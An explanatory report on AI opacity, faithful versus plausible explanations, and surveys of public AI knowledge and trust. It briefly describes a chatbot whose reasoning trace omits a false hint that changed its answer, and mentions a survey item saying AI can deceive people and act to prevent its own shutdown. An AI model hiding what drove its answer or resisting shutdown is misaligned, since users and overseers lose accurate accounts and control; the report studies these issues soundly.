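# Public understanding of opaque AI systems and the false confidence that shallow explanations create

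## What makes an AI system opaque, and what counts as understanding it?

An AI system is opaque when the people who use it, oversee it or live with its decisions cannot follow how it gets from an input to an output. A bank's scoring model takes in a loan application and returns a risk of default. A chatbot takes in a question and returns a paragraph. People see the input and the output but usually little of what happens in between, which is why they often call such a system a black box. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the missing part by producing explanations, which are accounts in words, numbers or pictures of why a system produced a given output. The explanations that convince people are not always the correct ones, and this mismatch is more common than a newcomer might expect.

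### Three sources of opacity

Sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency knows how its system works but will not disclose it. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people never learn to read code or a statistical model. The third is scale and complexity, which can keep even the engineers who built the system from understanding it. Each calls for a different remedy. A court can order a company to open its files, and an adviser can read them for someone who lacks the training, but neither helps much if the developers cannot work out why the system produced a given output.

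Legal scholars have written about secrecy as a separate subject. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines the two reasons decision-makers usually give for it, which are that disclosure would reveal trade secrets to competitors and that applicants who knew the rules would game them. Either reason may be true in a given case, but a firm could also use it to hide a poor system, so Cofone and Strandburg want courts and regulators to test such claims before accepting them.

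### From an application to a score, and from a prompt to text

For an experiment reported in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) built a small model that scores loan applicants. They took seven columns from a public set of 614 loan requests, including the number of dependents and the credit history, and used standard software to build 100 decision trees from the data. A decision tree is a series of questions about the applicant, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Each tree uses a random selection of the columns, so their verdicts often differ. The model combines these verdicts into one number for each applicant, a risk of default between 0 and 100 per cent.

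Anyone can read one of these trees, but reading all hundred doesn't explain the score. The score is a tally over a hundred different chains of questions, and the same fact about an applicant can count in favour in one chain and against in another. The seven columns allow only 384 different applications, so someone could print a table of the score for every possible applicant, but it wouldn't show why an applicant gets that score. Nobody could print such a table for a model that also takes in incomes, loan amounts and other figures that can have any value.

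A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network, which is a very long formula made of simple units. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the basic design. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the right answer is at first the next word of a text in the training data; later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer its developers want. When a user types a prompt, the software splits it into pieces of words, turns the pieces into numbers and runs them through the network, which returns a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks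 one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this a hundred or more times to write a paragraph.

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that no programmer chose and that carry no labels. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons they are so hard to read. The network spreads its work over many components that operate at once, and it stores several pieces of information in the same set of numbers. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, it may retrieve a memorised fact, match the eight times table and carry out something like a division, all in parallel, so there may be no single route to report. Developers face much the same difficulty as everyone else. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies Claude learns in training "arrive inscrutable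 to us". Its method for tracing parts of the computation captured only a fraction of what went on, and a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort.

Stein and Raidl add that people may not know what patterns in the world the finished network relies on, or may not understand how training produced that network. A designer can record every weight at every step and still be unable to explain why training went as it did. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the whole course of training depends on the data. Without those properties, the network would not learn in the same way, so some opacity may be permanent. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a philosophical argument by analogy.

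Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate the problem of technical opacity. They argue that developers choose the type of algorithm, that an interpretable one often performs only slightly worse, and that developers can still disclose plenty about one that isn't interpretable, such as its objectives and training data. This argument is strong for loan scoring. A lender who uses a hundred decision trees when one would perform nearly as well has chosen a system that is hard to follow, which looks a lot like secrecy. The argument is weaker for chatbots. Researchers have trained language models designed to be easier to interpret, but Barez and colleagues note that such models would have to be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well, which is currently impractical.

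### Opaque is not the same as unchecked

People can check a system without understanding it by comparing its outputs with known answers. Developers routinely keep part of their data out of training and test the finished model on it. According to Stein and Raidl, if the model does well, developers accept it and usually put it to use. Chromik and colleagues held back a fifth of their loan requests, and their model classified 83 per cent of those correctly. About a third of the requests in the data ended in default, so a rule that predicted repayment for everybody would have been right about 68 per cent of the time. We can therefore know that the model had learned something useful, even if we can't explain any single score.

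A single accuracy figure does not show what kinds of mistakes a model makes or whom they affect. A lending model might mark good borrowers as risky or let bad ones through, and its errors could fall mostly on one group of applicants. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose that decision-makers disclose an error profile, which gives the rate of each kind of error for each group. Disclosing these rates would not reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system. If the profile were lopsided, the decision-maker would have to justify it or disclose more. Testing can reveal such problems. In Cofone and Strandburg's opening case, it showed that Amazon's CV-screening tool, since abandoned, put women at a disadvantage.

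A system can also be transparent but untested. Suppose a clinic uses a paper scorecard that adds two points for age over 65 and one for smoking. Every patient could follow the scoring, even if nobody had ever compared the scores with what happened to the patients.

Checks cover only the cases somebody thought to try. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose model will be in the real world. This is the best practical reason to also want understanding, since someone who knows what an output depends on has some basis for expecting trouble in cases that no test covered.

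### What kinds of explanation there are

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for how the system behaves in general. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as an example of a local question. Its global example is a standard model of epidemics, in which a few equations with two adjustable rates determine the whole course of an outbreak, so anyone who has the equations can work out what would happen at other rates. Large neural networks can rarely be explained this way, so most explanations the public sees are local. Under the slightly stricter definition in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), a local explanation should also cover small deviations from the case at hand.

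Local explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input factor a number for its contribution to one output. In the loan experiment, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent. Dependents may not lower the next applicant's risk, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if the credit report had been clean. Another form, found in chatbots, is the reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its final answer, which users often see in summary. Many explanations are after-the-fact, meaning that a separate method or the model itself produces them once the answer exists.

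An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. It is faithful if it correctly describes which factors caused the output and how. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

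Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Testing faithfulness requires examining the system itself, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as decisive and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation always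 loses something by simplifying, so it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

Barez and colleagues break the faithfulness of a reasoning trace into four conditions. In their example, a user asks a chatbot for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The trace works out the third side (13 cm) and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may go through the same steps but answer 32, without mentioning the hint that changed its answer.

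Causal relevance requires that reversing any step would change the answer. If the model copied 32, its calculation of the third side had no effect on the answer. Causal dependence requires that the conclusion come from the stated reasoning, and here it came from the hint. Completeness requires that the explanation disclose every critical factor, so a trace that leaves out the hint is incomplete. Soundness requires that the reasoning be correct by the standards of its field, and this reasoning fails because 5 + 12 + 13 is 30, not 32.

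Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet they also concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The concession seems right. If the trace had shown that the answer came from the hint, it would have been a faithful account of a mistake, and very useful to the reader. An account can also meet the conditions without reporting every internal calculation, as long as it gets the important causes right.

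### Felt and tested understanding

Felt understanding is how well people say they understand a system, while tested understanding is how well they can predict what it will do in new cases. When people's felt understanding exceeds their tested understanding, they have an illusion of understanding. This is related to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one knows how something works in more detail than one does.

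Chromik and colleagues measured both. Participants rated their own understanding of the loan model from 1 to 7, where 1 meant being able to name what information the model uses and 7 meant knowing how much each value counts and how the values interact. They then answered eight questions. In six, they saw a new applicant and chose which of five bands the predicted risk would fall into. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants the model would rate as most, or least, likely to default.

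Researchers mostly use two tests of this kind, and *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives a careful version of each. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a stated change to the input. Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 undergraduates, using one model that judged film reviews and another that predicted incomes from personal records. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, so that any gain could be attributed to the explanations. In the forward test, the students saw explanations only for cases they were not tested on, because an explanation can give the answer away. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, because otherwise a student could do well by judging the film review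 and ignoring the model.

The study tested five explanation methods and found a clear gain in only two cases. Listing the factors that weighed most in a case raised students' accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points. Pointing to a similar known case raised it by 9 to 10 points in the counterfactual test. The margins of error were wide, so some of the other methods may have helped a little. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so a study that only asks people whether an explanation was good does not measure whether they understood.

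More recent work often replaces the human predictor with a second AI model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had such a model predict how three language models would answer a further question about a passage, with and without an explanation of an earlier answer. A stock phrase quoting the sentence that had most influenced the earlier answer improved exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain shrank to about 2 points. Reasoning traces helped most, by 18 to 24 points, but a trace from one model also helped predict a different model's answers. Part of the gain must therefore come from information about the passage, which is a reason not to treat successful prediction as proof that an explanation is faithful.

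The counterfactual test is clearest when someone can make the change and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked a language model about a short piece of code that picks a random number. The model misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected the variable names "max" and "min", which suggest a range that the arithmetic does not produce. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. They learned this without examining the model's weights. They also gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, but the tools did not improve its forecasts of the effects of such edits. The tools' output usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other.

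## How much does the public know about how AI works, and how much does it think it knows?

In the summer of 2026, 59 per cent of American adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. When researchers asked the same people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, the average respondent got 48 per cent right. Daily users of AI averaged 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. These figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project whose latest findings appear in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

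The 59 per cent is a share of people and the 48 per cent is a share of statements, so the difference between them does not measure overconfidence. Comparing daily users with everyone else is more informative. Daily users make up 27 per cent of adults, so only about half of the remaining adults can have claimed to understand the basics. Daily users were therefore about 30 points more likely to claim understanding, but their scores were only about one point higher. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concluded that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That may be so, but confident people may also take up AI sooner, and a single round of questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

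The 48 per cent score on the 2026 quiz may reflect admitted ignorance as well as mistaken belief, and only mistaken belief is false confidence. Rutgers University's announcement doesn't list the statements or the answer options. But in *Survey Highlights Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence*, Schumann describes the project's first quiz, in late 2024, as eight statements that respondents could mark as accurate, inaccurate or "not sure". If the 2026 quiz kept that third option, a person who knew five of the 12 answers and marked the rest "not sure" would score 42 per cent without holding any false beliefs, while someone who guessed "accurate" or "inaccurate" at random every time would average 50 per cent.

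Another weakness of the 2024 quiz was that respondents could reach the "high knowledge" group by calling every statement inaccurate. Five of the eight statements were false, and five correct answers were enough to qualify. The group held 23 per cent of respondents.

The 5,154 people in the 2026 survey came from an online panel rather than a random sample. The researchers set quotas for age, race, region and other traits, and weighted the results to match the population, including its internet use. People who join online panels may still be more comfortable with technology than other people. That could inflate the 59 per cent figure, though it is less likely to explain why daily users and everyone else had similar scores.

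### What self-ratings measure

Most large surveys outside the United States measure only what people think they know. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and 68 per cent agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, the figure was 64 per cent in the 2022 results, which predate ChatGPT. Chatbots seem to have changed people's opinion of their own understanding very little, although Ipsos has also changed its list of countries. In the 2025 survey, only 53 per cent agreed that they knew which types of products and services use AI, so at least 15 per cent of respondents felt they understood what AI is but did not claim to know which products and services use it.

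A person's rating of their own AI knowledge is a poor predictor of how they would do on a test. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers to rate themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and to answer 25 multiple-choice questions covering the same four areas. One question asked which classroom task called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's choice of words more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costume designs for video game characters.

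The two measures correlated only weakly. Some teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves, and some were about right, so the weak correlation doesn't mean that everyone is overconfident. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) cites earlier research on consumers and other groups, which also found that what people know is often unrelated or only loosely related to what they think they know. The Ipsos figures therefore measure only how well people think they understand AI.

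In autumn 2025 a polling firm asked 2,000 US adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it later or never would. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 24 per cent of respondents scored high, 61 per cent moderate and 15 per cent low. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

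Among high scorers on the quiz, 45 per cent described their knowledge as basic. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge had opinions closer to those of low scorers. For instance, 46 per cent of self-described experts and 39 per cent of low scorers supported unrestricted development of AI. This similarity doesn't prove that the self-described experts did badly on the quiz. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the quiz's questions about deception and shutdown favour people who follow the news about AI's dangers.

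### A database, a script or a person typing

Polls that offer specific wrong answers show which misconceptions people hold. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses data released from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. Eighty-six per cent knew that chatbots answer questions by writing text, but only 28 per cent knew that a chatbot does this by guessing which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Forty-five per cent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a human in the background writes each answer.

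The 28 per cent who chose the correct answer is close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. But nearly half chose the database answer, far more than random guessing would produce, which shows that many people share the same misconception. Regular users did no better, with 44 per cent choosing the database and 27 per cent the correct answer.

In the survey behind *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026), 21.5 per cent of teachers described ChatGPT, in their own words and without prompting, as something that searches the internet or a database. One wrote that it was "looking for information from the data center he has". The mistake is understandable because a chatbot's text box looks much like a search engine's, and many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Even when they do, the language model composes the reply piece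 by piece and can misreport the pages it has found.

Each wrong picture of how a chatbot works would lead people to expect a different kind of error. A database gives a wrong answer when someone entered a record incorrectly or failed to update it, and it returns nothing when it has no record. Someone who thinks a chatbot works this way would expect it to return nothing when it lacks the answer. They would take an exact date or page number as a sign that a record exists, and would see little point in asking the same question twice. But a language model produces a next word whether or not its training data contained the answer. It can cite a nonexistent book as fluently as a real one, and it may cite a different book the next time. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", but that is also learned text, and the model may not produce it when it should.

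People who think a chatbot's answers are scripted would expect a person to have approved every sentence. They would expect an unusual question to get a stock apology, as it did from older customer-service bots, and would take a full answer as a sign that somebody had prepared it. But with a language model, the stranger the question, the less likely it is that anyone has ever checked an answer to it. The few who think a human is typing the replies would expect human mistakes, but they would also expect somebody to be paying attention and to notice, for example, if the user described a medical emergency.

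Searchlight also asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine per cent knew that the systems learn from huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought programmers had written down rules for writing. People who believe in rules would expect a programmer to be able to find and fix an error quickly, but a language model has no written rule to correct. Another 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions, which is partly true, since developers use human-written answers in the later rounds of training. Frequent users did better on this question, but they were no more likely to know what happens when they press enter.

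Mishra suspects that the database picture leads people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how often people with each picture accept wrong answers. The correct option also carries a risk, because "guessing" suggests a system that is usually wrong, and a person who takes the word at face value may ignore good answers.

### Knowing that a chatbot makes things up

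People know more about how chatbots fail than about how they work. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Of these, 74.4 per cent agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53.3 per cent said they had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements can't fully explain these results, because 67.6 per cent also rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up.

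The vocabulary is less familiar. Only 46.6 per cent had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", the usual term for making things up, and about 40 per cent said they knew what it meant. In the Searchlight poll, 51 per cent picked the right meaning of "hallucination", 21 per cent thought the AI was creating images in its mind and 18 per cent thought it was overwhelmed by too many questions. Mishra infers that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but the Wisconsin results suggest that many of those people know it does and haven't learned the word for it.

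People are less sure what causes AI to make things up. About half of Eom and colleagues' respondents rejected the idea that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer, but 18 per cent accepted it and 31 per cent took no side. More than a third took no side on whether AI makes things up only when someone misuses it.

In addition, 41.5 per cent agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed. The statement is true in one sense, because a chatbot normally waits for a prompt. But models also do things nobody told them to do, such as inventing a reference or, in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, misjudging a piece of code because of its variable names. A person who takes the statement literally will blame a bad answer on a bad instruction and reword the prompt, when it would be better to check the answer.

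### Do people who know less want AI more?

For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) surveyed 301 people online, and 64 per cent predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim new AI products at better-informed customers.

Their own seven studies mostly found the opposite. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all (1) to handing in its text unchanged (5). Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.05 lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. In another, the researchers compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI products in countries with more AI expertise, even after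 adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. But the expertise measure counted things like AI job titles and programming activity, so it reflects a country's specialists more than its public.

Tully and colleagues suggest that a sense of magic explains why people who know less about AI tend to be more interested in using it. Someone who doesn't know how a computer could predict whether a joke is funny may feel awe when one does, but anyone who knows about pattern matching sees that the task doesn't require a sense of humour. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored low on AI knowledge rated AI as less capable and feared it more than high scorers did, yet were slightly more interested in using it. In the last study, low scorers were keener than high scorers to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but less keen to use it for other tasks.

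The evidence is weaker for chatbots than the original paper's title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the one study, with 401 participants, that asked about past use of real products. The original analysis averaged five kinds of tool into one score. The reanalysis separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. For those other four, the predicted chance of never having used a given tool rose from 50 per cent among people far below the average test score to 82 per cent among people far above it. For writing assistants it rose only from 27 to 35 per cent, and whether that slope was statistically significant depended on which other traits the analysis adjusted for. Low scorers had tried more kinds of AI product, but it is much less clear that they used chatbots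 more.

Careless answering could produce part of this pattern, because a participant who clicks at random will fail the test and also report using tools that most people have never tried. It probably doesn't explain all of it. Tully and colleagues screened that sample with an attention check, and their result for students held when they excluded those who had failed an attention check.

The national surveys fit the flatter result for chatbots. Daily users in the 2026 Rutgers survey scored about the same as everyone else, and Schumann reports that in 2024 people with more income and education both knew more about AI and were more likely to use and trust it. So there is little reason to think chatbot users are especially ignorant. The studies support the narrower claim that people who don't know how AI does humanlike things are often more willing to let it do them.

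### Drivers don't need to understand engines

It may not matter whether the public understands how AI works. Few drivers can explain how an engine works, yet most drive safely. By the same reasoning, someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't need to know about next-word prediction.

People can drive without understanding how an engine works, but they do know a good deal about how cars fail. They learn that wet roads lengthen the stopping distance and that a red light on the dashboard means trouble. This knowledge is enough partly because the signs of a failing car are usually easy to notice: the engine stalls, or the brake pedal goes soft. A wrong answer from a chatbot, however, can look exactly like a right one. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of US adults that summer, only 20 per cent said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.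 In the Wisconsin survey, 53 per cent said they had seen a convincing wrong answer, but respondents could report only the errors they had noticed.

Cars are also consistent. A car that brakes well on a dry road today will almost certainly do so tomorrow, so a driver learns its limits by driving it. A language model may answer a question correctly but fail when a few words are changed. If users rarely find out which answers were wrong, they learn little from long practice. That would explain why experience seems to help so little in the surveys. In the Searchlight poll, 49 per cent of users and 52 per cent of non-users knew what a hallucination was, a difference too small to suggest that either group knew more.

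Drivers also borrow other people's understanding. A mechanic can open the bonnet, find the worn part and replace it, and engineers know why it wore out. No one can yet do this reliably for a large language model. (How far anyone checks AI systems before people rely on them is a separate matter.)

Still, knowing how a system fails can substitute for knowing how it works, provided that people can tell which outputs are at risk and can check them without too much effort. A student who knows that chatbots invent references can look up each one in a library catalogue without understanding language models. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical users, who learned to doubt any answer with highlighted punctuation, did well for the same reason. A traveller who asks a chatbot to translate an allergy warning into a language he cannot read may know that chatbots make mistakes, but he cannot tell from the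 screen whether this translation contains one. That knowledge helps him only if it leads him to ask someone who speaks the language.

A test for recognizing AI output works only as long as the systems keep making the same mistakes. For a while, people could spot AI-made pictures by counting the fingers. Newer image generators usually draw hands correctly, so anyone who still relies on that test will mistake AI-made pictures for photographs.

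Even a crude idea of the mechanism helps people anticipate failures that nobody has warned them about. Suppose a user doubts an answer and asks the chatbot, "Are you sure?" The chatbot generates more text, which may repeat the error with an apology or abandon a correct answer. It doesn't go back and check a record, as someone who thinks of it as a database would expect. A user who has read one sentence about next-word prediction can work this out in advance. That sentence won't tell her which questions the model gets wrong, which even experts have to find out by testing it.

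Neither kind of knowledge helps a loan applicant much. He sees one score, has no correct answer to compare it with and usually cannot choose a different model. Even if he knew that the lender's system misjudges one applicant in six, he would not know whether it had misjudged him. The lender can compare thousands of scores with what borrowers later did, so the lender is the one who needs to know how the system fails.

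## Do people see the risks of AI that nobody has checked?

People can worry about AI in general and still miss a particular risk. Someone may tell a pollster that AI will harm society, then ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together and take both because it says yes. To recognise the risk, that person would have to notice that nobody had checked the answer and that a mistake could hurt them. When an institution uses AI to make decisions about people, those people first have to find out that AI is involved. Pollsters have often measured general worry about AI, but much less often whether people can spot a particular risk.

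### How worried people are, and about what

More Americans are negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys for Our World in Data, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to take. In a Pew Research Center poll in June 2026, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll that March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expected the reverse. The negative shares are almost equal, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll. A middle answer may therefore attract mostly mild optimists, although the two questions also differ in other ways.

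A survey question can also prompt a worry that people didn't have before. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73 per cent said they were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but some respondents may never have thought about it until the interviewer raised it.

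Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea at the University of Zurich in three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. One group read five news items about AI catastrophes, another read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how much each would matter.

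Participants in the experiments thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe and about equally serious if they happened. Reading about catastrophe raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. People who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter somewhat less in one experiment, but not in a larger one with 4,800 people. Public worry about AI is therefore not mainly about catastrophe. However, participants were rating harms that the researchers had listed, which is easier than noticing a harm in daily life.

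Worry also varies by subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas in two US surveys. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, while 57 per cent expected a positive effect on medical research. For the effectiveness of government services, 31 per cent expected a negative effect and 24 per cent a positive one. Only medical research had a more favourable balance of positive and negative answers. So people seem relatively relaxed about AI in government, although respondents who were thinking of shorter queues may not have considered the risk of wrong decisions.

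### Acting on an answer without checking it

In one week of May 2026, about a quarter of American adults acted on an AI answer without checking it elsewhere. The figure comes from a poll of 1,501 adults, published in the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). The network, a forum for government and business, released the poll with the research firm Morning Consult on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies profit when people use AI, though this finding does not make their products look good.

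In the same week, 28 per cent of adults asked a chatbot about a symptom or medication, 21 per cent about money or taxes and 21 per cent about a legal question. The network's headline mentioned both the medical figure and the unchecked answers, but the network did not report how many people acted on medical answers without checking them. Someone who asked about a rash and then phoned a doctor could still be among the quarter who acted on unchecked answers if she also followed a chatbot's recipe without checking it.

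Adults who use AI several times a day make up 18 per cent of all adults but roughly two-fifths of those who had acted on its advice without checking. Fifty-eight per cent of them had done so, partly because someone who asks 50 questions a week has more chances to skip a check than someone who asks two. Daily users were also more likely to say they always check answers against another source (34 per cent, compared with 15 per cent overall).

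The 15 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the network describes it first as a share of Americans and then as a share of users. Another 18 per cent said they check most of the time. If both figures are shares of users, a third of users usually check. If both are shares of all adults, about half of users usually check, because a third of Americans have never used a chatbot.

In the AP-NORC poll from the summer of 2026, 42 per cent of adults said it was difficult to verify AI-generated information, and 20 per cent said it was easy. Yet 35 per cent said it was easy to get reliable information from AI in their daily lives. So at least 15 per cent must think they can easily get reliable information from AI but don't find it easy to verify. They may be judging by how sensible the answers sound, or because nothing has gone wrong so far.

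Confidence is also rising. AP-NORC found that 50 per cent of adults were at least somewhat confident in information from AI, up from 35 per cent in 2024, although only 9 per cent were very or extremely confident. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80 per cent of daily users trusted information from AI at least somewhat, compared with 20 per cent of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

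It is often reasonable not to check an AI's answer. Nobody needs a second source for a film suggestion, and a cook can taste that a recipe has too much salt. The risk is greater when a mistake could do serious harm and the user won't notice it in time. A patient who follows a wrong answer about whether to make up for a missed tablet may feel fine until it harms her. She can easily check the answer in the leaflet or with a pharmacist. A tenant who asks how long he has to contest an eviction will find the answer harder to check, because the deadline depends on where he lives and he may not know which rules apply to him.

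### Who should make the decision

People are more cautious about letting AI make decisions about them than about using it themselves. In the 2026 survey from Rutgers University, 72 per cent of American adults had used a major AI tool. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent wanted no AI involved at all. Some would let it assist, including 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole.

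About three-quarters of respondents also said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, and similar shares said the same about companies evaluating customers and schools evaluating students. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with any of these requirements.

Part of the objection concerns fairness and a lack of control. YouGov (2026) found that 32 per cent of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23 per cent trusted it to make ethical ones. *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 53 per cent of adults said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their health care.

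The British public takes a similar view. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They told respondents that developers often intend AI to be faster and more accurate than people, but that its decisions may not always be explainable. Only 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. Valuing explanations this highly makes sense if they let people catch errors, which depends on whether they are faithful.

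### Few people know where these systems operate

In the UK, 97 per cent of people have heard of AI, according to DSIT, the government's technology department. Far fewer know where institutions use it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 90 per cent had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 24 per cent had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The welfare figure has barely changed from 19 per cent in the previous survey, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’*.

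Smaller surveys had similar results. In the Pittsburgh area, Pitt Cyber's *Public algorithms survey* (2023) found that 8 per cent of residents had heard of an algorithm that their local governments used to help make decisions. Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* reports that three-quarters of 1,000 UK adults surveyed could not name any government use of AI. Appian, which sells automation software, commissioned the survey.

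AI in welfare decisions worries more people than facial recognition in policing does, although far fewer have heard of it. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 91 per cent of respondents saw facial recognition as beneficial and 39 per cent were concerned about it. For AI in welfare decisions, 47 per cent saw it as beneficial and 59 per cent were concerned. So few had heard of this use that at least two-thirds of those concerned must have learned about it from the survey.

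Once they knew, many picked out specific dangers. From a list of possible problems with welfare systems, 60 per cent chose overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgement, and the same share chose failure to account for differences between individuals. The list helped them, but the result suggests that people can recognise a risk when somebody points it out.

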